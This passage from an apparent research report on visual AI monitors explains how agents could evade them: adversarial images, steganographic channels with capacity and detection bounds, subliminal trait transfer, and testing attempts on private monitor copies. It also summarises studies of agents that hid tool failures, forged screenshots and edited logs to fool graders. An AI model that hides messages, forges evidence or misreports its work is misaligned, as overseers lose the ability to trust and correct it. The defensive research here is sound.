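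### Effects on people

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that image changes designed to mislead artificial neural networks also slightly bias human judgements (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, *Nature Communications*). The finding doesn't mean that a person would mistake an elephant for a clock, as a network might.

There is some evidence that people and networks respond to the same features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes several networks produce for the same picture largely cancels the noise specific to each network and can reveal recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a frog.

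Other experiments suggest that the overlap is small. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, people seldom chose the label a network gave to an adversarial image. Their agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and answer options. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. These findings don't rule out a slight bias, because a change can shift someone's judgement without making them choose the network's label.

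A person would therefore still read most altered screenshots correctly. But a reviewer who sees only the screenshots the monitor flags would never see the ones on which the attack succeeded.

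## How messages can be hidden in images

A message hidden in an image by steganography can pass a monitor that reads every image correctly, whereas an adversarial image works only if it makes the monitor misread something. The risk depends on how much information an image can carry unnoticed, how a sender and a reader could come to share a code, and whether anyone in between can find or destroy the message.

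### The prisoners and the warden

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) presents the problem of hiding messages as a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They may exchange letters, but a warden reads them all and punishes the prisoners for anything that looks like code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. When an AI agent hides a message in an image, the agent is one prisoner and the visual monitor is the warden. The other prisoner could be a second agent, a later copy of the first one, or a person outside.

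Simmons's own solution left the visible text alone, so a warden who understood every word of the letter would learn nothing about the secret message. Some message systems add extra bits that prove who sent a message. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, he writes that two parties can use some of these bits for a secret message if they accept weaker protection against forgery. With 20 such bits, a forger has about a one in a million chance of guessing them all. If the prisoners use eight of them for their secret, the chance rises to one in 4,096.

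A passive warden inspects each letter and either delivers it unchanged or raises the alarm. An active warden alters letters before delivering them. American postal censors did this during the Second World War, when they deleted the X's in lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased, apparently because the wording carried a hidden message.

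A visual monitor that receives a copy of a picture and raises alarms is a passive warden. It becomes an active warden only if the developer's software alters the picture before the picture reaches anyone else.

### How often a passive warden must miss

Whether a passive warden can succeed depends on how different message-carrying pictures are from ordinary ones. Let *C* be the probability distribution of ordinary pictures and *S* the distribution of pictures with a message inside. Their relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

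D(*C* ‖ *S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂ [*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible pictures *x*. Christian Cachin proposed in 1998 to call a hiding method ε-secure if this is at most ε bits. If it is zero, the method is perfectly secure. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) explains, the two distributions are then exactly the same, so no test can tell the pictures apart.

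The measure puts a limit on every possible warden. Suppose a warden raises a false alarm on a share α of ordinary pictures and misses a share β of the message-carrying ones. Reducing a picture to "alarm" or "no alarm" can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so

α log₂[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂[(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε.

For a warden who never raises a false alarm, α = 0 and the first term disappears. What remains is log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, or

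β ≥ 2^(−ε).

With ε = 0.1, such a warden misses at least 93% of the messages, however much computing power it has. Accepting some false alarms helps only a little. The table gives the limits the inequality implies for this value of ε.

| Ordinary pictures flagged | Most message-carrying pictures the warden can catch |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% |

These limits apply to a single picture. For independent pictures the relative entropies add up, so 50 pictures at 0.1 bits each total 5 bits, and the guaranteed miss rate falls from 93% to about 3%. A sender who is nearly safe with one picture may be easy to catch over many, if someone tests all the pictures together. The bound also applies only to passive wardens, because an active one can destroy a message without detecting it.

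### How much fits in a picture

A 1920 × 1080 screenshot contains 6,220,800 colour values, each between 0 and 255. A one-step change in a value is invisible, so a sender could store one bit in each. That makes about 778 kB, enough for a novel of roughly 130,000 words.

This raw capacity doesn't account for the risk of detection. A white background has the value 255 everywhere, so any program that counted pixel values would detect a scattering of 254s. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a uniform picture is a much less secure hiding place than a textured one. Forms and spreadsheets are mostly uniform, so a typical screenshot can probably safely hide only a tiny fraction of 778 kB.

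Safe capacity also grows more slowly than the picture. Suppose a sender changes *m* of a picture's *n* values. Relative entropy is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so for small changes it normally rises with the square of the share changed. Each value then contributes about *c*(*m*/*n*)², where *c* depends on the picture and the method. If the values are independent, the total is

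*n* × *c*(*m*/*n*)² = *cm*²/*n*.

Keeping this below ε requires

*m* ≤ √(ε*n*/*c*).

A picture with four times as many pixels can safely hide a message only twice as long. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* derives this square-root law for a single picture "under the right conditions" and tests it on three real hiding methods. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) points out that the larger picture then carries half as much hidden data per pixel.

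The law assumes that the altered values also occur in ordinary pictures. A pure white background doesn't contain them, so a single altered pixel could reveal the sender. Some versions of the law include a factor that grows slowly with image size. With the factor in *A study on the invariance in security*, going from 1920 × 1080 to 3840 × 2160 allows a message about 2.2 times as long, instead of twice.

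The same arithmetic applies to a run with many screenshots. If a sender can hide 1,000 bits in one screenshot at a given risk of detection, it can hide only about 10,000 bits across 100 screenshots at the same overall risk, or 100 bits in each. But if the monitor judges each screenshot separately and never combines the evidence, the sender could hide close to 1,000 bits in every one.

### Choosing a picture instead of altering one

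The square-root law applies to a sender who hides messages by altering existing pictures, which leaves slight traces each time. A sender who makes the pictures can instead hide a message by choosing among pictures it might have made anyway.

Suppose an agent draws each chart in one of four colour schemes, chosen at random with equal probability. If two bits of an encrypted message pick the scheme instead, the charts keep exactly their usual distribution, because encrypted bits look random. The relative entropy between charts with and without a message is therefore zero, however many charts the agent draws. A monitor gains no evidence of a message from seeing more charts, while the total message grows in proportion to their number. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes this escape from the square-root law to the sender's ability to write the cover,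 the innocent-looking material that carries the message.

The limit is then the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the agent's ordinary choices are. A choice among four equally likely schemes has an entropy of two bits. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a perfectly secure method for a broad class of sources, in which the number of hidden bits per item approaches this limit. An agent that always draws the same chart from the same data has zero entropy, so it can't hide anything this way.

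Exact sampling may be more realistic for generated images than for photographs. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that perfectly secure systems for digital media will probably never exist, because neither the sender nor the warden knows the source perfectly. That is a good argument about photographs, since nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs, but it is weaker for generated images, because the generator itself defines their distribution. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) describes methods that place a message in the randomness from which a diffusion model (a common type of image generator) produces a picture. With these methods, there is no unaltered original for a warden to compare the picture with.

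A computer-using agent can hide far less information in images than an agent that renders whole pages or images, because the browser and the operating system draw its screen. It can still choose which window to open first or where to leave the cursor, but each such choice carries only a few bits.

### A code that training produced

Simmons's prisoners have to agree on a code before the warden separates them, but two networks can learn one without prior agreement if a developer trains them together.

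Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks that translate between aerial photographs and street maps. One network, *F*, turns a photograph into a map, and the other, *G*, turns a map into a photograph. The researchers trained them on about 1,000 pictures of each kind. Additional networks checked whether the results looked like real maps and real photographs. Training also penalised a failure to get back to the starting picture, through the loss

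‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖ + ‖*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*‖,

where *x* is a photograph and *y* a map.

A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, yet *G* recovered the missing detail. On one white roof, it restored a pattern of black dots where the map showed only plain grey. *F* had written this detail into the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, which became visible when Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast. The networks scored well on reconstruction without learning the translation the researchers wanted, which is a form of reward hacking.

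Random noise of only about three steps on the 256-step colour scale disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the signal. Smooth noise, which varies gradually across the picture, did little harm. The signal was therefore mostly in fine detail, where people are least likely to notice it.

The receiver, *G*, had also adapted to the sender. Chu and colleagues could make *G* produce any aerial photograph they chose by adding a faint signal to almost any map. The signal needed became smaller as training went on. Such a map is an adversarial image for *G*, but *G* had in effect learned this vulnerability during training.

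The networks that checked the maps were passive wardens, and the hidden signal got past them. The experiment doesn't suggest intent, but it shows that three conditions are enough to produce a hidden signal: the sender and receiver train together, a picture is the only link between them, and they score better when more information gets through. Training two agents to cooperate by exchanging pictures would create the same conditions, but training one agent alone would not, because nothing would be learning to read its pictures. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the networks an open place to put the extra information, such as a fourth image channel, so that training doesn't reward hiding it, but they leave testing this to future work.

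### Traits that pass through training data

Models that start from the same weights can also pass on information without an agreed code. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in *Nature* in 2026. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the main experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A "teacher" model with a preference for a certain animal produced data, and the researchers filtered out every explicit reference to the animal. A "student" model trained on this data still acquired the preference, even in a version where the data was only sequences of numbers. Nature Asia reports that this worked in the original study when both models had the same origin, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student.

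A short calculation shows why a common origin helps. Suppose both models start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher's training has moved its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move by

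η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

Δ · (η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Imitating numbers can move it towards the weights that also produce the preference. If the two models start from different weights, *J* differs between them and the argument no longer holds.

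The study also included an experiment with images, in which the teacher was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. It had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs that its training did not use. The student learned only to match those three. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student reached over 50% accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives 10%.

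In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times with the same starting weights for teacher and student. The student trained on 60,000 images of random noise and never saw a digit, yet its accuracy averaged 55%, ranging from 26% to 76% across runs. The overlap from the calculation was tiny but positive in 78% of training steps. When the researchers removed it from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student learned to match the spare outputs just as well.

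The researchers generated the images in this experiment at random, so the images carried no message. The signal was in the three numbers the teacher gave for each image. The experiment shows that training data can transmit a visual skill that nobody would notice by inspecting the data, not that a model hid something in a picture.

Tang and colleagues tested how closely related the models have to be. They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal, and counted the runs in which the student was more likely to name it than any comparison student trained on neutral data.

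| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for versions of Pythia, a small language model, and the last pairs Pythia with OLMo, another small model. Even the bottom rows have more such runs than chance would produce. So the effect doesn't require a common origin, but it is usually weak without one.

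A skill can pass between language models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student built on the same base model trained on those answers. The student's counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a second set-up. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, while its control scored 9.3%.

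Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but in 13% without them, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so the adapter can't be the whole explanation.

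Some of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Someone who compared the Pythia teacher's numbers with the original model's might therefore have noticed the difference in frequencies.

None of these experiments transmitted a trait through model-generated images, so they don't show that a chart or a screenshot can carry one. They are still a reason for caution when a developer trains a monitor on the output of an agent that shares its base model. The monitor could acquire some of the agent's traits, even if a person has checked the data.

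### Detecting hidden messages

Detection programs look for statistical traces that people can't see. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of these programs on 12 hiding methods, seven that hid a whole picture inside another and five that hid text. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

The best detectors were nearly perfect when the researchers trained and tested them on the same hiding method and the same collection of pictures. On one collection, the strongest detector averaged 0.997 for hidden pictures and 0.969 for hidden text. It still scored 0.999 on the hiding method that best preserved the cover, which changed each colour value by only about 1.3 steps out of 255 on average. A program can thus easily detect a message that people can't see. Most detectors need less than two milliseconds per picture,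 so a developer could check every screenshot.

The results were much worse when the test differed from the training.

| What changed after training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| The collection of pictures, with the same hiding method | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| The method for hiding pictures | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| The method for hiding text | 0.98 | 0.00 |

These are some of the worst cases. Two of the methods for hiding messages in pictures left such consistent traces that most detectors still found them in the other collection. Half the test pictures contained a message, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. A score of 0.03 means the detector caught at most about 3% of the messages. A developer relying on it would see hardly any alarms and could easily conclude that few pictures contained messages.

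*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) explains why detectors become much less accurate when images come from a new source. Camera sensors, settings, editing and compression all leave their own statistical patterns, and a detector trained on a curated collection learns to spot a hidden message's traces against the patterns in that collection. This is less of a problem for the developer of a visual monitor than for a social network, because the screenshots come from known machines with known browsers and fonts. The developer can collect as many clean examples as needed, but still doesn't know the hiding method.

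The detector also has to examine the original file, because a monitor often receives a smaller copy of the screenshot. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which may erase the traces of a hidden message. In that case, a recipient who gets the full-size file can still read a message that the detector cannot find in the monitor's copy.

Reading a hidden picture may be easier than recognising that one is there. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) reports that a single trained decoder, without adjustment, revealed the content of pictures hidden by models it had never seen. Decoders from all the hiding models tested could do this to some degree. A warden could run such a decoder on suspicious images and inspect the output. This approach applies to whole pictures hidden by neural networks, but a short encrypted message would look like random bits even if the warden extracted it correctly.

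Nobody has a reliable sample of ordinary text to compare with covert text between agents. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes measuring how much more useful a text is to a reader who can decode it than to one who can't.

### Removing messages without finding them

An active warden can re-encode every picture in case it contains a hidden message. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. People hardly notice the loss, but it erases a faint message hidden in the fine patterns, like CycleGAN's. Regeneration goes further. It uses an image generator to add noise to the picture and then remove it, filling in new fine detail in the process.

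Frants and Agaian measured how such treatments affect Pulsar, a method that hides data while a diffusion model generates an image. They made 64 images of 256 × 256 pixels, each containing 8,192 bytes of hidden data. Their own treatment combines a light regeneration step with a small change calculated to disrupt decoding. Similarity in the table is SSIM, a standard measure where 1 means identical.

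| Treatment | Decoding failed | Wrong bits | Similarity to original | Bits that could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 28.8% | 1.000 | 8,800 |
| JPEG at quality 90 | 89% | 48.5% | 0.989 | 40 |
| JPEG at quality 70 | 100% | 49.3% | 0.967 | 10 |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 59% | 48.2% | 0.964 | 60 |
| Light blur | 13% | 47.1% | 0.980 | 160 |
| Strong blur | 100% | 49.0% | 0.870 | 20 |
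| Light regeneration alone | 8% | 47.0% | 0.997 | 170 |
| Regeneration with the disruptive change | 98% | 48.6% | 0.994 | 40 |

The failure rates need care, because the researchers counted decoding as successful if up to 48% of the bits were wrong. Random guessing gets 50% wrong, and even the untouched images had 29% wrong. The last column is a rough calculation of what the error rates imply. If each bit is wrong independently with probability *p*, then information theory limits the share of the data that can get through to

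1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

By this measure, the treatments that stopped few messages worked far better than their low rates suggest. Light regeneration failed to stop 92% of the messages, but it cut the information that could get through by about 98%. The same calculation gives a reason not to rely on the 100% figures. Ten bits are too few to smuggle a document but enough for a signal agreed in advance, and a sender who needed to transmit only that signal could repeat it many times.

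Websites sometimes remove hidden messages by accident when they compress uploaded pictures. Sun and colleagues hid pictures inside other pictures, uploaded ten of these to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, and then downloaded them. The hidden pictures survived on X and Instagram but not on Facebook, which compressed the files more heavily. A sender who knows how a platform processes pictures can train a hiding method to withstand that processing to some extent, so Sun and colleagues suggest varying the compression at random.

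Removing hidden messages also removes some detail from the image, which matters more for an account number in small type than for a holiday photograph. A developer can avoid some of this loss by letting the monitor read the original and sending only the cleaned copy to other agents. Cleaning that protects the monitor from adversarial images serves a different purpose and has to be applied to the copy the monitor reads.

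Re-encoding and regeneration can't remove a message that is part of what the picture shows. In *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025), a box placed in the north, east, south or west of an image stands for one of four messages, and regeneration would leave the box where it was. The researchers trained a program to find the box and move it, and a classifier then got the direction wrong every time. This method has the same drawback as the wartime censors' moving of watch hands, because the picture no longer shows what the sender put in it. It would be unsuitable for a sales chart, for example, where moving the bars would change the data.

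For charts and pages, a developer could have the agent hand over only the data and let trusted software draw the picture. The agent then can't control individual pixels, but it may still be able to choose the colours or the order of the bars, unless the software sets those too.

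## What an agent would need in order to deceive its monitor

In the experiments on altered images, a researcher chose the picture, had similar models to practise on, could check which versions worked, and wanted the model to fail. A monitored agent may have none of these advantages. To deceive its monitor deliberately, it would need some form of all four:

- influence over what the monitor sees
- knowledge of the monitor, or of a model that makes similar mistakes
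- feedback on what works
- a disposition to deceive, meaning a tendency to create false impressions when that helps it get what it is after.

What an agent needs depends on the deception. To fake a success message, it needs influence over what the monitor sees and a disposition to deceive, and the message works if the monitor is credulous. To make an adversarial image, it also needs knowledge of the monitor or feedback from it, because random changes almost never mislead a model. Adversarial images can transfer between similar models, so an agent that could run a model similar to the monitor would have a rough substitute for that knowledge or feedback.

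A short calculation shows how much feedback matters. Suppose 5% of an agent's attempts would get past the monitor, independently of each other. Someone who can test 100 attempts on a private copy of the monitor will find at least one that works with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If the first alarm ends the run, an agent without a copy of the monitor has a 5% chance of deceiving it. Many agents that shared their results could do better, but they would set off 19 alarms on average before the first success, which would give the developer plenty of warning. A developer who can't remove a monitor's errors can still make them hard to find by keeping copies of the monitor from agents and ending each run at the first alarm.

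The four conditions apply only to deliberate deception. Training alone can also produce misleading habits, as it did in the robot that opened the wrong drawer.

### Four kinds of agent

The table compares four settings but leaves out disposition, which depends mainly on how developers trained the agent rather than on what the monitor looks at.

| Setting | Influence over the picture | Knowledge of the monitor | Feedback on what works | What a designer can withhold |
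|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that only clicks in ordinary programs | Partial: it chooses what is open and types text, but the programs draw the screen | Little, unless the monitor runs on the agent's own model | Only the alarms it notices | Control over when screenshots happen; the reasons for alarms |
| Agent that writes the page being rendered | Large: it sets nearly everything on the page | Possible, if it can run or query similar models | It can look at its own page, and test it on any model it can reach | Access to other models; control of the browser that takes the picture |
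| Agent that generates images | Nearly complete, down to single pixels if it can edit the file | Possible, on the same terms | It can compare many versions before submitting one | Editing tools; the number of versions; delivery of the exact file |
| Robot on camera | Physical only: it can move objects or block the view | Little, if the controller only moves the arm | Slow, because every attempt is a real movement | The camera feed; the positions of extra cameras |

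Physics limits what the robot can do. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) make the same point about driving in *Adversarial Policies*, where they note that pedestrians and other drivers can change what a car's camera records but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

Many agents belong in more than one row. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) gave agents 114 long desktop tasks that required both the screen and the command line. One agent, GPT-5.5, took screenshots through the command line 2.2 times as often as through the supplied screenshot tool. An agent with a command line can also draw a picture and save it under a screenshot's filename, which gives it the influence of an image generator even if its job is to click on a screen.

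A designer therefore has to ask who produced each picture. One of the judge prompts in *FocusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for screen-using agents, states that the screenshots are authentic. This is reasonable if separate software took them, but if the agent could have supplied them itself, the prompt tells the judge to trust images it has reason to doubt.

An honest agent can use the reason for an alarm to correct a mistake, so hiding the reasons also prevents some of these corrections.

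### Winning by being misread

Gleave and colleagues showed that an agent can exploit another model's errors just by the way it behaves. They used simulated two-player robot games, including one in which a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner was a published agent trained against earlier versions of its opponent, which should have prepared it for many styles of play.

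The researchers froze the runner, called the victim, and trained a new blocker against it. The blocker could play as many games as it liked but could not see the victim's weights. Because the victim never changes, it becomes part of the environment, and the blocker has an ordinary single-player learning problem. It tries to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)],

where *s*ₜ is the state of the game at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the blocker's action, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The reward *R* was positive for a win and negative otherwise. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the victim had needed.

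The resulting blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner often fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers also tested a runner that could not see the blocker, by replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
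|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see an ordinary blocker, but became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the adversarial one, so the adversarial blocker must win through what the runner observes. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone doesn't explain the result.

These controls matter even more in team games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making one team member act at random could greatly raise a team's failure rate. If a team loses after an adversary takes over one of its members, it may have lost only because it was missing a useful player.

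Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, and the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But when they repeated the attack on the improved runner, a new blocker won at least as often as the first. The new blocker lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the extra training may have removed the confusion and left only a physical weakness.

Later work found the same problem in much stronger players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into letting a large ring-shaped group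 of stones be captured. The same strategy beat other Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it. A system can therefore be very good at a task and still lose to an opponent that looks for its errors.

However, the attackers needed a lot of access. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they couldn't read its weights.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on examples of the attack, alternately training attacker and defender, and replacing the type of network. The first two largely stopped the attacks used in training, but none of the three stopped newly trained adversaries. A new adversary won 81% of games against a defender that had gone through nine rounds of alternating training, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. It still exploited ring-shaped groups,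 which human beginners can easily learn to defend.

### Why a monitor is not a game opponent

These results show that one agent can mislead another through behaviour alone. They don't establish how often agents could mislead monitors, because the two situations differ in several ways.

The adversarial policies had unlimited practice against a victim that didn't change, and they learned from every win and loss. A deployed agent usually has neither a copy of its monitor to practice against nor a clear signal of whether it fooled the monitor. An agent that trains against a monitor's verdicts has both, so adversarial policies are a better model of that kind of training than of ordinary deployment.

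The adversaries also had only one goal. A blocker can lie on the floor because it wins whenever the runner fails. An agent that wants to send money to the wrong account has to complete the payment and also make it look normal. The games suggest that such constraints help the defender. In a sumo game where a player who falls loses at once, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. This worked very well against one victim, but against two others the adversary won less often than an ordinary opponent did.

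A monitor can respond to a strange scene by raising an alarm, whereas a player has to move at every step. The adversarial blocker pushed the runner's network into highly unusual internal states, and a monitor could treat states like these as a warning sign. The runner overcame the attack when it stopped looking at the blocker, but a monitor has to keep watching the agent it oversees.

Finally, the runner received positions and forces as numbers, not images. In a comparison of two sumo games, the adversary did much worse when it controlled 15 of the victim's input values than when it controlled 24. The robots' bodies also differed, so this is only weak evidence that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of its inputs. A screenshot has millions of values, but they make a monitor more vulnerable only if the agent can set them.

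The set-up in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is closer to monitoring. A simulated person and a robot can see each other but can't cross the road between them, so the person can affect the robot only by being seen. But unlike a monitor, which only has to judge what it sees, the robot has its own task to do.

### Agents that hide failures from users

The broadest evidence on whether an agent would use such an opportunity concerns text reports to users. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with a problem such as a broken tool or a missing file. Nobody asked the agents to lie or put them under special pressure.

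The researchers call the behaviour upward deception, after subordinates who hide bad news from a superior. If Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *g* is the goal, *R* is the final report and τ is the trajectory, it occurs when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*).

In other words, the report indicates success and the trajectory shows failure. An agent that invented something but said so counted as honest.

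| What went wrong | What the agents did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacked the information needed | Answered without saying so | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| There was no download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% |
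| | Invented the file | 22.3% |
| The file to download did not exist | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% |
| | Invented the file | 45.0% |

The rates varied widely. When the file did not exist, GPT-5 never hid the failure, though it often wrote a substitute file and labelled it as synthetic. But when its reading tool was broken, it answered without reporting the failure in 62.5% of tasks. Each model faced only 40 tasks of each type, and GPT-5 was also the judge, so small differences between models mean little.

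The definition requires only a mismatch between the agent's report and its trajectory, so an agent can meet it without intending to deceive. Some of the behaviour looks like a habit of producing an answer in the requested form. When the researchers dropped the requirement for a fixed answer format, the rate of unreported failures fell by 22 to 40 percentage points in the three models they tested. Telling agents not to guess and to report problems lowered it by 33 to 48 points, but 25% to 50% of cases remained. In a further test, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures with the broken reading tool fell from 92.5% to 25%, but undisclosed use of the wrong file fell only from 52.5% to 45%.

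Some agents also seem to adapt to what they think a reviewer will check. *Why do models task game*, a study of agents that only appear to finish their work, asked GPT-OSS-120B to guess a number from unreliable hints. The answer was in a file it was not supposed to read. When the researchers said that a grader would review all its commands, cheating fell sharply. When they said that a grader would review a log of its guesses, which the model could edit, it cheated about as often as before (45 of 94 runs, against 41 of 98) and faked log entries in 26 of those 45 runs. Telling an agent about oversight can deter it or show it what to forge, and in this experiment the outcome depended on whether the agent could edit the evidence. This is a reason to give monitors an independent record that the agent can't write or alter.

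*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the outside evaluator METR, describes agents that worked together to fool an automated scorer, partly because they had false beliefs about what it checked.

### Forged screenshots

*WeaveBench* is closer to visual monitoring, because its tasks often call for screenshots as proof of work. Before every run, the agents received a policy that forbade drawing fake screenshots and warned that a vision-language model would detect them. An agent that couldn't take a screenshot could leave a note explaining why and lose only the points for that item.

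Some agents have forged screenshots. Li and colleagues examined 2,209 runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, of which 1,735 failed. They attributed 17.6% of the failures, about 305 runs or 14% of the total, to synthesised pictures. In a related case, an agent that had to capture three panels of a dashboard captured only one, then relabelled parts of that picture as the other two.

The judge, an agent running on GPT-5.5, flagged a forgery only when it could quote evidence from the trajectory, such as the command that drew the picture, so the count may leave out forgeries that left no such evidence. A judge that saw only the finished work missed more. It passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of tasks, compared with 33.3% for the judge that read the trajectory, although not all of that difference came from fake pictures.

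The agents' motives are harder to establish. One agent was asked to capture an astronomy image in a viewer, but the viewer would not start, so it drew the image with a plotting library. It wrote in its reasoning that this was acceptable when the visualisation was the deliverable. The policy did make that exception for charts, but the task had asked for pictures from the viewer. The agent may have misread the rule or convinced itself that a convenient reading was correct.

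*WeaveBench* also reports that reward hacking made up a growing share of failures as models became more capable. The researchers summarise this as weak models going silent and strong models forging. But that share can grow just because better models make fewer other mistakes, so the finding doesn't prove that stronger models forge more often per run.

In a second case from *Why do models task game*, researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to add a dark theme to a web application and take a screenshot for review, but the browser it needed was missing. In 22 of 175 runs, the model supplied a mock-up without telling the user. Its written reasoning contained no plan to deceive. In one example, it expected reviewers to notice that the picture was not real, yet it stated in its final message that the normal screenshot command had produced it. A monitor that looks for stated intentions would probably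 miss such a run.

### What nobody seems to have reported

Agents have, unprompted, forged images to show a judge or reviewer. But no public report seems to describe an agent that, on its own initiative, made an adversarial image or hid a message in a picture to get past a safety monitor.

That absence is some evidence that such behaviour is not both common and obvious in the agents people have studied closely, but it is weaker evidence against rare or well-hidden cases. If reviewers who would recognise every case inspect *n* independent runs and find none, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. If they would recognise only a share *d* of cases, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). For ten thousand clean runs, the limit would be 0.03% with perfect reviewers and 0.3% with reviewers who catch one case in ten. Nobody appears to have published *n* or *d* for altered or message-carrying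 images.

Agents may also have had little opportunity or reason to try. Many monitors read only text, and few agents can practise against the monitor that watches them. Where a crude forgery is enough, an agent gains nothing from subtler methods. We therefore can't use the absence of attempts to predict what a more capable agent would do with full control of an image and a copy of its monitor.

Research on AI control is based on the premise that safeguards should hold even if the agent works against them. A designer who accepts this can start by limiting the agent's influence, knowledge and feedback, without knowing whether the agent is disposed to deceive its monitor.

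## Making the vision model harder to deceive

Limiting an agent's influence leaves the monitor as easy to mislead as before. A developer can make the monitor harder to deceive by retraining its image encoder, showing it many noisy copies of each picture, cleaning the pictures first, or using several different models. Researchers developed these methods mainly to defend against adversarial images.

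### Training on the worst case

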